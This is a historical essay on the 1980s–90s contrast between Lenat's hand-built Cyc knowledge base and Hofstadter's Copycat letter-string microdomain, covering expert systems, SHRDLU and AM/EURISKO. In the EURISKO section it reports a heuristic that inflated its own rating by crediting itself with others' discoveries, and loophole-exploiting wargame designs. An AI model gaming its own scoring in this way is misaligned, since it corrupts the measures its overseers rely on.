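# Large knowledge bases or tiny domains: the 1990s dispute over how machine intelligence would scale

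## Expert systems, toy worlds and the problem of scale before 1984

In the 1980s and 1990s two research programmes in artificial intelligence started from opposite ideas about what computers lacked. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford University, thought they lacked knowledge. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project in Austin, Texas, whose staff set out to encode common sense by hand, including facts that nearly everyone knows and nobody writes down, such as that a dead person stays dead. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, believed that nobody yet understood the mechanisms of thought and that accumulating facts would not reveal them. His group studied those mechanisms in deliberately tiny domains. Copycat, its best-known program, solves puzzles about strings of letters. The dispute continued for more than a decade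 in papers, book reviews, interviews and mailing-list posts, and included forecasts of when machines would reach general intelligence and how much computing power they would need.

Both men were reacting to a series of programs that researchers had written since the mid-1960s. These programs did impressive things within a small area but failed outside it. The problem of scale was how to get from such programs to general intelligence.

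### Rules and inferences

Many of these programs were rule-based. A rule-based program has a knowledge base of facts and rules written in a formal language, and an inference engine, which draws conclusions from them. The rules usually have the form IF some conditions hold, THEN conclude something.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from about 1987, Lenat gave this if-then rule from medical diagnosis: IF the doctor asks during the intake interview whether the patient has X, and the patient answers yes, THEN the patient has X. Suppose the knowledge base contains the facts that the doctor asked about headaches and that the patient answered yes. In a single inference, the engine matches both conditions, substitutes "headaches" for X, and adds the fact that the patient has headaches. The new fact can trigger any other rule that has headaches among its conditions, and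 a chain of such inferences leads to a diagnosis. Some engines work forward from the facts, while others start from a possible diagnosis and search backward for rules and facts that would establish it. Both kinds only compare symbols, and the symbol "patient" has no link to sick people.

The rule fails when X is a history of insanity in the family and the patient lies about it. Whoever maintains the program traces the wrong diagnosis back to the rule and adds an exception for things a patient might lie about. Eventually another case forces another exception. Lenat pointed out that the exception for lying is common sense rather than medical knowledge, which is one reason the original rule left it out.

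### The blocks world

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1970. The program conversed in typed English about a simulated table holding coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a simulated arm that could move objects. A user could tell it to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it into the box. SHRDLU parsed the sentence, searched its description of the table for a block that fitted, planned the moves (first clearing other objects off the block if necessary) and showed them on a screen. When a user asked why it had moved a block, it looked up the goal that the move had served and printed it. If "the pyramid" could mean any of several pyramids, it asked which one.

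Researchers called such a simplified setting a microworld. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the MIT laboratory, admitted that most statements about a microworld would be false of the real world. They still hoped that a collection of microworlds would be useful in combination.

SHRDLU's success depended on features of its tabletop world that do not carry over to larger domains. The program had a complete list of what existed, so it could resolve almost any ambiguity by checking that list. Nothing moved unless the arm moved it, and no object was half inside the box. To add a jug of water, or a second person with plans of their own, a programmer would have to change the planning procedures as well as extend the word list.

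Language about things beyond the table brought a further difficulty, which Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, described for language programs in general. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) compares "The box is in the pen" with "The ink is in the pen". The first pen is an enclosure for animals and the second is for writing. Grammar doesn't show which is meant, so a reader relies on what they know about the sizes and uses of things. A programmer can supply the facts that one story requires, and may then feel that the problem is solved, but on the next page the story turns to something else and requires new facts. Winograd gave up the approach, and in 1986 published a book with Fernando Flores that argued against it.

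### Expert systems and brittleness

Expert systems avoided ordinary conversation altogether. Their builders picked a specialist task, interviewed people who were good at it and wrote what they learned into rules. The model was DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began around 1965 to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum showed what each kind of chemical knowledge contributed in one case, the compound C20H43N:

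| Knowledge in use | Candidate structures |
|---|---|
| Topology alone | 42,867,912 |
| Chemical valences | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that searching all 43 million structures would have required a computer about 43 million times faster, while in 1965 one could already get the same effect by talking to chemists. From cases like this they drew what they called the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a program performs a hard task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it contains.

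MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a program that made the diagnosis, another that explained its conclusions, and a third that let experts update the knowledge base. MYCIN's reasoning method was simple, and its conclusions compared well with those of specialists. Many useful tasks turned out to be narrow enough for the same approach. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules brought a program to the level of a competent practitioner, and that as many again took it much of the way to the level of a full expert. The rules did not have to be right at the start, because experts could watch the program make mistakes and correct them. By 1987 there were thousands of expert systems in engineering, geology, finance and other fields.

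Their common weakness was brittleness. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, took the term from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who had complained in 1983 that expert systems were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually could not recognise their own limits. According to Lenat, MYCIN chose between five kinds of meningitis better than most doctors, but if asked about a broken bicycle, it would have named the kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely had. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of a skin-disease program that might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. Both cases are imaginary, but they follow from how the programs work. Without a rule that only living things catch diseases, the program matches the car's spots to measles and makes the diagnosis.

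People also reach the limits of their knowledge, but less abruptly. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit falls back on general electronics, then on experience with other machines, and finally on switching it off and on again. Expert systems had no such general knowledge to fall back on. Lenat and Feigenbaum described a program that schedules milling machines in a factory. If someone accidentally drilled a hole through one machine's base plate, most people would see at once that it could still take large parts but not small ones, which would fall through. The program cannot use this fact because it describes the machine at one fixed level of detail, chosen for speed.

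The same shortcuts prevented builders from connecting many expert systems into one broad system, which was the obvious way to scale up. Each builder had simplified time, belief and physical objects to suit the task at hand, so the simplifications were incompatible. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that connecting the systems would require nearly everything that people take for granted about the world.

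### AM and EURISKO

Lenat's own early programs were meant to avoid the labour of writing rules by finding new knowledge themselves. For his 1976 doctoral thesis he wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, which had no set problem to solve and looked for interesting mathematics. It began with 115 concepts, mostly about sets and functions, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat later described heuristics as compiled hindsight in *The Nature of Heuristics*. AM kept a list of rated tasks, took the highest-rated one and applied whatever heuristics fitted it. These could define a new concept, look for examples of an existing one or add further tasks to the list.

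One of Lenat's favourite heuristics was to take a function and look for the inputs that produce an extreme kind of output. For the intersection of two sets, an extreme output is the empty set, which results when the sets have no members in common. AM arrived at the concept of disjoint sets this way. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, the same heuristic picks out numbers with very few divisors, such as the primes, which have exactly two. AM also reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat recognised these results and gave them their familiar names.

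AM eventually stopped producing interesting results. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributed both its early success and its later halt to the way it stored concepts. Each definition was a short program in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, and AM made new concepts by editing these programs. The definition of "set of sets", for example, tests whether something is a set whose members are all sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Such edits often worked when definitions were two lines long. But as AM built new concepts out of its earlier discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and editing them rarely produced anything useful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown stressed another limit: AM could not produce new heuristics for the new fields it entered, so it was still exploring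 numbers with rules Lenat had written beforehand.

It is uncertain how much credit AM's heuristics deserve. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna objected in 1984 that Lenat's published description left out too much for anyone to reproduce the program. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, granted in an online posting that AM's behaviour was new and interesting, but called the work a methodological failure because no follow-up studies had determined what caused that behaviour.

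Lenat's remedy was EURISKO, which stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept so that heuristics could modify heuristics. At first almost every modification was useless or harmful, because many heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long. Over six years Lenat broke them up into many small labelled slots and cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, after which the modifications began to work again.

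EURISKO's most famous result came from a war game, *Traveller*, in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's design had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. In a typical first exchange of fire, its fleet lost about 15 ships and the enemy about 5, which left 81 against 15. The fleet won the tournament, and a new EURISKO design won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat credited the victory 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to the program. Every morning he had gone through its output and removed heuristics he thought were bad. He also had to deal with a heuristic that earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture turned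 up.

EURISKO also produced a compact new component for three-dimensional computer chips. It did worse in mathematics, the field AM had worked in. After about 500 hours it had examined a thousand further concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, but Lenat reported no powerful new heuristics for sets or numbers.

His explanation of these limits changed over the next few years. In 1983 he blamed poor representations and missing heuristics, and advised choosing fields that few people had explored. By 1985 he and his colleagues were writing that machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding all had trouble scaling up because they lacked a large base of real-world knowledge. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum compared AM and EURISKO to a campfire too small and too far from the trees to start a forest fire. In their view, a program learns by relating new things to what it already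 contains, and AM and EURISKO had started with too little knowledge.

The war game doesn't fit this diagnosis well. EURISKO won by finding loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew cut the number of men to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 men a crew of 101, and the first hit still left them with 100. Lenat wrote in 1983 that the program's lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. The mathematical results are compatible with either explanation. Deciding between them would have required running EURISKO again on top of a large store of general knowledge, and no such store existed. In *Discovery Systems*, an MIT working paper, Haase (1987) noted that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared. He also called Lenat's attempts to explain the trouble a novelty in a field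 that usually dropped its programs after a few showpiece examples.

### What "narrow" and "scale" mean

SHRDLU, MYCIN and Copycat are all narrow programs, but they were kept narrow for different reasons, so "scale" means something different for each.

Researchers who built microworlds such as the blocks world left things out to get started and expected to put them back later. Scaling a microworld means adding objects, words and kinds of event until it approaches the real world. If each addition takes as much work as the last or breaks what was there before, that counts heavily against the microworld.

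Expert systems were narrow because their users wanted one job done. A hospital that wanted advice on infections, for example, did not need MYCIN to do anything else. Adding rules within a single job worked well until only rare cases remained. Scaling became a problem when someone wanted to broaden a system by moving it to a neighbouring task or joining it to other programs.

Hofstadter's letter strings are what this report calls a microdomain, a tiny domain chosen to isolate one mechanism of thought. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must decide what xyz changes to. The obvious answer would replace z with the next letter, but there is none, so the solver has to look at the strings in another way. Hofstadter's group wanted to know how people do that. They did not claim that a small program would become intelligent just by being made larger, and giving their program, Copycat,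 a longer alphabet or ten thousand more facts would not have helped answer that question. The explanation has to scale, in the sense that the same mechanism should also be at work when people see likenesses between things other than letters. Evidence that it works only for letters would count against the project, but the program's ignorance of everything else would not.

Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that a simple problem has too many solutions, so researchers learn little about intelligence from a program that solves one. They thought researchers should raise both the difficulty and the breadth of the tasks they give a system. Hofstadter's group, in contrast, assumed that a mechanism is easier to see when there is little else around it.

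## Cyc: the plan to write common sense by hand, 1984–1990

Lenat began Cyc with Mary Shepherd at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an Austin research consortium of American companies. Cyc's name comes from "encyclopedia". In a 1995 article for *Communications of the ACM*, Lenat recalled that they had thought success unlikely but had seen no alternative. They reasoned from his diagnosis that AM and EURISKO had started with too little knowledge.

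### The argument for hand entry

The papers of 1985 and 1987 contain an argument with four premises:

1. A program learns a new thing by relating it to things already in its knowledge base, so the more the knowledge base contains, the faster the program can learn.
2. Every program so far, including AM and EURISKO, has contained too little for learning to go far.
3. Existing methods of reasoning are good enough, and knowledge is the bottleneck.
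4. The knowledge that people share is limited, and a team can write down enough of it in about ten years.

The conclusion is that people should enter knowledge by hand until the program can acquire it faster by other means.

Lenat and colleagues supported the first premise with Marvin Minsky's observation that people usually learn what a new thing is by working out which familiar thing it resembles and remembering the differences, rather than from scratch. A child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car is doing this. Builders of expert systems did something similar when they copied and edited an existing rule instead of typing a new one. They rarely found a close match to copy in a system with a few hundred rules, but in a very large one they usually would.

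Lenat also used an example from language to argue for the same premise. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it means the demonstrators. As with the two meanings of "pen", grammar doesn't settle which is meant, and a program that knows nothing about police and demonstrators will misread the texts it might have learned from.

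Human infants seem to be a counterexample, since they learn a great deal without being given a knowledge base. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that evolution has shaped a newborn's brain to pick up useful facts about the world, and that its senses deliver edges, shapes and motion rather than raw data. They thought that explaining how this works was probably beyond twentieth-century science. They thereby conceded that at least one kind of system can acquire common sense without hand-written facts. The case for Cyc therefore also depended on writing the facts being easier than building a system that learns as an infant does, and they did not estimate how hard building such a system would be.

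The third premise appears in the 1987 paper as the "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis". Lenat and Feigenbaum argued first that researchers already understood deduction, induction, analogy and generalisation well enough, and second that a reasoning strategy is itself knowledge, which people can write down like any other. The second reason does little to support the premise, because researchers can only write down strategies they have worked out. The first was doubtful for analogy, on which Cyc was to rely heavily. Two years earlier, Lenat and his colleagues had admitted that their ideas about analogical reasoning might not scale up. Hofstadter rejected the premise outright, and his group chose to study analogy.

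### Hand entry, reading and discovery

Lenat and Feigenbaum divided the work into three stages. In the first, people slowly write a large and broad knowledge base. In the second, the program contains enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading texts, absorbing databases and talking with people. In the third, it reaches the limit of what anyone knows and has to make discoveries through its own research projects.

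They explained the order with a graph of three learning rates, each plotted against the amount already known. The rate of hand entry stays roughly constant, because a person types at about the same speed whatever the size of the knowledge base. Learning from language starts near zero and speeds up as the program understands more of what it reads. The point where it overtakes hand entry is the knowledge threshold. Both rates drop to zero at the frontier of human knowledge, since nobody can supply the next fact. Discovery also starts near zero and keeps getting faster, but over most of the graph it is slower than asking someone who already knows.

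Lenat and Feigenbaum sketched the curves without measurements and left several of their features open. As the knowledge base grew, hand entry might slow down because related concepts would be harder to find, or speed up because there would be more to copy. They wrote that only building the knowledge base would settle which effect was larger. They considered the evidence overwhelming that programs need specific knowledge for hard tasks, and strong that programs need broad knowledge for unexpected ones. For the three-stage programme they claimed only a "moderate basis".

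Lenat and Feigenbaum used a newspaper story to show why reading had to wait for the second stage. On 7 April 1987 they took the first article they saw, the lead story in the *Wall Street Journal*, about a lawsuit between the oil companies Texaco and Pennzoil. Within two sentences it described a legal battle, a court that had dismantled a protection, and a crippling bond that had pushed a company to the brink, all of them physical metaphors. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a reader understands such metaphors by comparing the lawsuit with physical things such as falling, pushing and injury, whereas dictionaries list extra meanings for each word. On this view, a program needs to know about the physical world before it can read business news.

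### From encyclopedia articles to what readers know

The first plan used a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. Lenat's group would encode about 400 articles, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. A larger staff of 10 to 50 people would then add the rest by copying and editing similar entries. To enter the article on Britannia metal, for example, someone would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differed between the two alloys.

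The staff began by encoding the text of the articles, but an encyclopedia omits whatever its writers expect every reader to know, and Cyc needed that knowledge most. So for each stated fact, the staff also wrote down the other facts a reader needs to understand it. They also asked what a reader would infer had happened between each sentence and the next. Finally, they collected questions that anyone should be able to answer after reading the article, and when the program answered wrongly, they added the knowledge it lacked.

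The group's first article was three sentences about coke, a hard, grey, porous fuel made by heating coal without air and used to extract metal from ore. It did not explain why anyone would use up coal to make coke, or coke to make metal. A reader assumes that the product is worth more than what went into it. The staff entered this assumption as a general assertion about industrial processes, so that it would also apply to making cheese and glass. They also wrote down other unstated facts, such as that a process uses up its fuel and that half a lump of coke is still coke.

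Lenat and colleagues reported that explaining each of these facts soon led to basic facts about human motives, economics and everyday physics, rather than to an endless chain of further facts. They were surprised that economics and motives played such a large role, and that short articles left almost nothing to infer between sentences. The sentences about coke, for example, could stand in any order. Readers had to make such inferences mainly in long articles and in history, where people react to what has just happened.

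They illustrated a gap of this kind with a pair of sentences from John McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." St Helena is the Atlantic island where the British held Napoleon after the Duke of Wellington had defeated him at Waterloo. A program that understood the passage should be able to say whether Wellington heard of the death and whether he outlived Napoleon. The group found that it would need assertions such as these:

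- People react to an event only if they are aware of it and have some interest in it.
- To be aware of an event, a person must be alive and must witness it or hear of it.
- Nobody can be in two places at once.
- A person lives for one continuous stretch of time.
- News of what famous people do, including their deaths, spreads widely, and it is especially likely to reach important contemporaries and people close to them, such as allies and enemies.
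- Wellington and Napoleon were important contemporaries and bitter enemies.
- European countries had regular communications with one another.

The program first has to connect the sadness with the death, which neither sentence does explicitly. Wellington reacted to the death, so he knew about it. He was therefore alive after it happened and had either seen it or heard about it. If the knowledge base also places him in Europe at the time, he was not on the island, so he must have heard about it. Napoleon was dead by then, and people live only once, so Wellington outlived him.

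The last three assertions explain why the passage is unsurprising. If Napoleon's barber had died on St Helena that day, a reader would not expect Wellington to know. To explain why news of famous people travels, the group wrote down more general facts about human goals: listeners are curious, speakers like to feel important, and anyone bringing the news to a man of Wellington's rank could hope for a reward. Cyc was to use the shallow assertion about famous people most of the time, and the deeper ones only when the shallow one failed.

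The staff found all these assertions by introspection, which the 1985 article called an adequate tool. Their list shows which facts are enough to justify the two answers, but not that a human reader goes through the same steps. The difference hardly mattered for Lenat's purposes, since he wanted a program that reached sensible conclusions, whereas Hofstadter wanted to know how people reach them.

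In the autumn of 1985, an average new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles this would fall to one new entry for every ten articles, because once they had encoded lions, for example, panthers would need almost nothing new. They wrote that if the number did not fall, that would be a finding about common sense, and they would need new ways to keep the knowledge base from growing out of control.

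### Frames and inheritance

Cyc's early knowledge base consisted of frames. A frame is a record for one concept, with named slots that hold what is known about it. After some revision the frame for coke looked roughly like this:

```
Coke
  kind of:            solid fuel
  colour:             grey
  hardness:           high, compared with other solid fuels
  main ingredient:    carbon
  used as input to:   smelting
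  left over from:     coking
```

The program could draw conclusions from frames by inheritance. If the frame for coke has no entry for some slot, the program looks in the frame for solid fuels, then in the one for fuels, and so on upwards. The staff could therefore state each fact once, at the most general level where it held. Their first frame for irrigation included a long description of how water gets from one place to another. They moved most of it up to frames for conducting water and conducting fluids, and finally to a general frame for transporting. Evaporation, cloud movement and rain then took little work to describe, because each is another case of transporting water.

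Each slot had its own frame, which recorded what could fill the slot and how to calculate a missing value. Choosing the right slot was difficult because a sentence could have several meanings. The group found six for the sentence that grebes have small wings. For example, the wings might be small in centimetres, small for a water bird, or small compared with the rest of the grebe's body. The article meant that grebes have smaller wings relative to their bodies than other water birds do. Each meaning got its own kind of slot. People writing for an inference engine had to choose one meaning every time, even though English speakers easily ignore such differences.

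Lenat and colleagues used the medical rule about intake interviews to show how this work would let Cyc find exceptions before they caused wrong diagnoses. The builder would first have to connect the term "asked in interview" to the rest of the knowledge base by marking it as a kind of querying. Querying is a kind of two-way communication, and the frames for communicating and remembering already list conditions for success. The two parties must understand each other and want to communicate, and their memories must be accurate.

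The program can now work out how the interview might fail. It finds no ready-made list, so it follows the definition of the slot for failures, gathers the steps of the action from all the more general frames, and negates each condition. The result is six exceptions to the rule:

- the patient did not understand the question;
- the doctor did not really want to ask it;
- the doctor misunderstood the reply;
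- the patient did not want to give the true answer;
- the patient remembered wrongly;
- the doctor misremembered what the answer meant.

The fourth covers the patient who lies about insanity in the family, although nobody has written a rule about lying to doctors. The program could also discount the second, because doctors provide a service to patients and have little reason to mislead them.

The demonstration used a handful of frames chosen to explain the method, so it is weak evidence about a knowledge base of a million frames. It also shows why inference would be hard to control. A patient may be deaf, or background noise may drown out the answer, and each further level of detail adds less likely exceptions. Lenat and colleagues proposed that Cyc return an early answer and keep searching in the background, so it also needed rules for when to stop.

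Cyc also used frames to draw analogies. For the simplest ones, the program compared two frames slot by slot. Irrigation delivers water to plants and helps them grow, and teaching delivers knowledge to students and helps them learn, so the slots correspond even where their contents differ. Larger analogies would match whole groups of frames. If Cyc treated medicine as warfare, bacteria would correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. A military rule about sending infiltrators among the enemy might have no medical counterpart, and the program would then suggest creating one. The same matching connects juries with doughnuts, because a jury has twelve members and shops sell doughnuts by the dozen. Lenat and colleagues gave this as an example of a useless analogy. They expected specialised rules of thumb to separate useful analogies from useless ones, but had not yet written most of those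 rules.

### From frames to logic

Frames suit facts about a single thing, such as coke's colour. Other facts fit them badly, and Lenat listed several kinds in 1995. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things at once. A statement about what one government believes another government wanted puts one claim inside another. "Every married person married someone" is about everybody and an unnamed somebody. The group therefore moved to a language based on predicate logic, in which an assertion names a relation and the things it relates, and can use words such as "every" and "some". In a simplified notation, with X standing for any person and E for any event, one of the assertions behind the Wellington example is:

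```
IF reactsTo(X, E) THEN awareOf(X, E)
```

Ordinary logic has a drawback for common sense, because a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. The usual illustration is about birds. If a knowledge base contains the assertions that all birds fly and that penguins are birds, it follows that penguins fly. Adding that penguins do not fly produces a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything at all follows from a contradiction. Cyc instead treated most assertions as true by default, which means true unless there is a better reason to think otherwise:

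```
IF bird(X)    THEN flies(X)         (by default)
IF penguin(X) THEN bird(X)          (always)
IF penguin(X) THEN NOT flies(X)     (by default)
```

Suppose Pip is a penguin. The first two assertions give an argument that Pip flies, and the third gives an argument that he does not. The inference engine collects the arguments on each side, compares them, and favors the third assertion because it is about penguins in particular, whereas the first is about birds in general. If the knowledge base records only that another animal is a bird, the program still concludes that the animal flies.

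Cyc originally gave each assertion a numerical certainty factor, such as 0.99982 for the claim that one can see another person's nose but not their heart. Nobody knew the real probabilities, so people made the numbers up. Someone who wanted one rule to override another slightly would adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place. This was manageable for one author with a few hundred rules. But when dozens of people entered rules, numbers that two of them had chosen for unrelated purposes could decide which rule prevailed, because any two numbers can be compared. The group replaced most of these numbers with explicit statements that one assertion was less likely than another.

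A second change concerned the circumstances in which an assertion holds. At first the staff tried to write assertions that held in general and put them all in a common pool. But even "You can usually see people's noses" assumes that there is enough light and that nobody is performing heart surgery. The group eventually attached assertions to contexts. A bundle of assertions that hold together in one context is called a microtheory. In a common pool, the assertion about noses contradicts "You cannot see anything," but both can stand if the second belongs to a microtheory about total darkness. To use an assertion in another context, the program must also bring its assumptions. The assertion about noses would bring the assumption of adequate light, which does not hold in the dark.

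Microtheories also allowed Cyc to contain several incompatible models of time, each adequate for common cases, and a fictional world with vampires. Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued in 1987 that a large knowledge base needs only local consistency, since physicists had worked productively for decades with both wave and particle models of light. A user no longer had to reconcile everything in Cyc before using any of it, but someone had to decide which contexts to create and how they were related.

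The remaining problem was speed. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs. A general theorem prover, a program that tries to derive conclusions from any set of logical statements, could spend all its time on irrelevant combinations. In 1985 the group was already storing ready-made procedures alongside the descriptions they came from, so the program did not have to work out common results again. By 1990 this had become a two-level design. People wrote assertions at the epistemological level, in a uniform language close to logic, and the system translated them into faster special-purpose forms at the heuristic level.

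For example, if Austin is in Texas and Texas is in the United States, then Austin is in the United States. At the epistemological level, the engine would have to reach this conclusion by matching a general rule about places inside other places against every pair of location facts. At the heuristic level, a small procedure follows the links from Austin upwards. The staff did not need to know which procedure would run, and programmers could replace it without rewriting any assertions. The engine was incomplete, meaning it could fail to find a conclusion that followed from its assertions. Lenat accepted this in exchange for speed and a more expressive language.

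### One million concepts

Whether the plan was practical depended on how much people know. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that a knowledge base of under a million frames would be enough, and they expected readers to find the figure insultingly small. They cited three recent estimates of about that size:

| Basis | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc's encyclopedia plan | 30,000 articles × 30 frames each | 900,000 |
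| EDR, a Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary | 200,000 words × one frame in each of a few languages | 1 million, with five languages |
| Marvin Minsky's rate of learning | 4 long-term memories an hour × about 200,000 hours from birth to age 21 | 800,000 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum called the estimates independent, and the estimates do have different starting points. But each also includes a multiplier that someone had to choose, and modest changes to the multipliers greatly alter the totals.

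The encyclopedia estimate of 900,000 frames assumes 30 frames per article. In 1985 the group had expected 400 very different articles to yield about 10,000 frames, or 25 per article, half of them general common-sense concepts. It expected the number of new general concepts per article to fall almost to zero as work went on. If each article kept adding 12 or 13 specific frames, the whole encyclopedia would yield around 400,000, only a small part of them common sense. Much of the 900,000 is therefore the kind of information encyclopedias print, such as the composition of alloys, and few people know more than a fraction of it.

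The dictionary estimate counts words rather than concepts, so "dog" and its Japanese equivalent each get a frame, although they stand for much the same concept. If the languages shared frames, the total would drop to about 200,000. But a word such as "pen" has several meanings and needs more than one frame, so the true number could be higher or lower.

Minsky's figure assumes a constant rate of four memories an hour, which the 1987 paper doesn't derive. The 200,000 hours include sleep, and counting only 16 waking hours a day gives about 490,000 memories by age 21. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that much of what people learn is about their own home, family and friends, which a shared knowledge base doesn't need.

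Two other approaches gave far larger estimates, one by counting the brain's neurons and their connections, the other by counting the details in mental images. Lenat and Feigenbaum set both aside because nobody knew how neurons store memories, and psychologists disagreed about whether mental images really contain so much detail. Those are fair reasons to distrust the larger estimates, but they don't show that the smaller ones are right. If people cannot put much of what they know about water or faces into words, all three of the smaller estimates leave that knowledge out. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected to learn the knowledge base's true size by trying to build it.

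They also thought that a program could manage with 20 to 50 per cent of the million. They reasoned that someone talking to the program picks a concept and expects the program to know it. If the program contains 30 per cent of the concepts people share, and people pick concepts evenly, it will recognise the concept 30 per cent of the time. Below some such level, it would fail so many times in a row that conversation would be pointless. They admitted that people might pick common concepts more often, in which case a smaller knowledge base would do. But a program that recognised only one concept in three would still be frustrating to talk to, and they did not explain why that rate would be enough.

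### The planned effort

Published accounts of Cyc give very different figures for the work required, partly because the figures cover different things. The earliest, from 1985, is 150 person-years. Lenat and colleagues assumed that a person would encode one paragraph a day, so 30,000 short articles would take 30,000 working days, or 150 years at 200 days a year. This estimate covered only the work of the larger staff who were to enter most of the encyclopedia by copying and editing. It left out the first 400 articles and about half of the common-sense knowledge, which Lenat's own group would encode much more slowly. It also left out learning by reading.

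The 1987 estimate for the whole first stage was just under a million frames, requiring about two person-centuries of work and $50 million over about a decade, or $250,000 per person-year. At 200 working days a year, each person would have to write about 25 frames a day, slightly fewer than the earlier estimate's one article a day at 30 frames each. Both totals therefore depend on the guess that an ordinary member of staff could encode the knowledge in a paragraph, including the unstated parts, in a day. Neither paper reports testing that speed with such staff.

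Neither paper contains a plan for 1,000 person-years or more. Later accounts that mention 2,000 person-years are adding up what the project eventually spent.

The unit of measurement also changed, from frames to axioms. In 1987 the goal was up to a million frames. In 1995 Lenat described the original goal as a million hand-written axioms, which are single assertions, and reported that the staff had entered about that many in a person-century of work, using about 100,000 concepts. A frame usually holds several assertions, and the simple one for coke above holds six. At that rate a million frames would contain about six million assertions, so a million axioms held considerably less knowledge than a million frames would have.

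## Copycat: the case for studying thought in a tiny domain, 1983–1995

Cyc could match irrigation with teaching only because its staff had already described the two in similar terms. Hofstadter thought that finding such descriptions was most of the work in making an analogy, and that nobody understood how people did it. He began the Copycat project in 1983 to find out. In *The Copycat Project*, a memorandum from MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, Hofstadter (1984) called it an experiment in nondeterminism and creative analogies. Melanie Mitchell turned the design into a working program for her doctorate at the University of Michigan.

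### Perception and analogy as one process

Hofstadter's group held that perceiving a situation and making an analogy are the same process. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview* describes a continuum that starts with recognising the colour red or a red apple on a brown table, and moves on to recognising a mess in the back seat of a car, then a mess in a friend's romantic relationship. Each time, the person must ignore most of the details to match what is in front of them to something in memory.

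In *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, Mitchell (2001) described a traveller whose flight left four hours late and whose four bags went missing. A listener replies that the same thing once happened to her, when she waited two hours and lost two of her three bags. She keeps the delay and the lost bags and ignores the cities and the numbers, although nobody told her which details mattered.

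Drawing an analogy sometimes requires replacing a detail instead of dropping it. In her dissertation, *Copycat*, Mitchell (1990) asked who the First Lady of Great Britain was. The American First Lady is the president's wife. Britain had no president, and its prime minister was Margaret Thatcher, so one answer is her husband, Denis. To reach it, a person replaces "president" with "prime minister" and "wife" with "husband". Replacing a concept with a related one is called conceptual slippage.

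Loosening "wife" makes sense only when the United States is compared with Britain, so a program that finished describing both countries before comparing them would keep "wife". Copycat therefore describes and compares at the same time, unlike programs based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, which treats comparison as a separate step.

These examples make it plausible that everyday recognition and clever analogies have something in common. They don't establish that the brain uses one mechanism for both, since two mechanisms could each ignore some details and keep others. The group could at least test, by writing a program, whether a particular mechanism was enough to produce slippages in the right places.

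### Why letters

Hofstadter came to prefer knowledge-poor domains after a false start. In "Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies", a column about the group's book of the same name, Swaine (1995) described an earlier project, Seek-Whence, which aimed to continue number sequences such as 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4. Hofstadter watched himself solve these puzzles and wrote facts he knew about numbers, such as that 27 is a cube, into his first program. He later decided this was a mistake, because the more the program relied on such facts, the less it revealed about how people find patterns in general. He called this the expert-systems trap. Another early program, Jumbo, worked on anagrams without a dictionary.

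Copycat's microdomain is nearly as bare. Hofstadter and Mitchell described it in *The Copycat Project*, a chapter of the 1995 book. (The chapter shares its title with the earlier memorandum.) The program has the 26 letters in order, the immediate neighbours of each, and small whole numbers, so it can record that fgh contains three letters. It has no information about the shapes or sounds of letters, the words they spell, or arithmetic facts such as t coming eleven letters after i. The alphabet does not wrap round, so nothing comes before a or after z. Unlike human readers, the program has no preference for reading from left to right.

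Hofstadter and Mitchell meant the remaining relations to stand for many others. "Successor" is a simplified version of any relation other than sameness, such as "parent of", "neighbour of" or "employed by". A string such as abc, in which each letter is the successor of the one before it, can therefore represent a family, a neighbourhood or a workplace. They argued that sameness and one other relation were enough to build an inexhaustible variety of structures.

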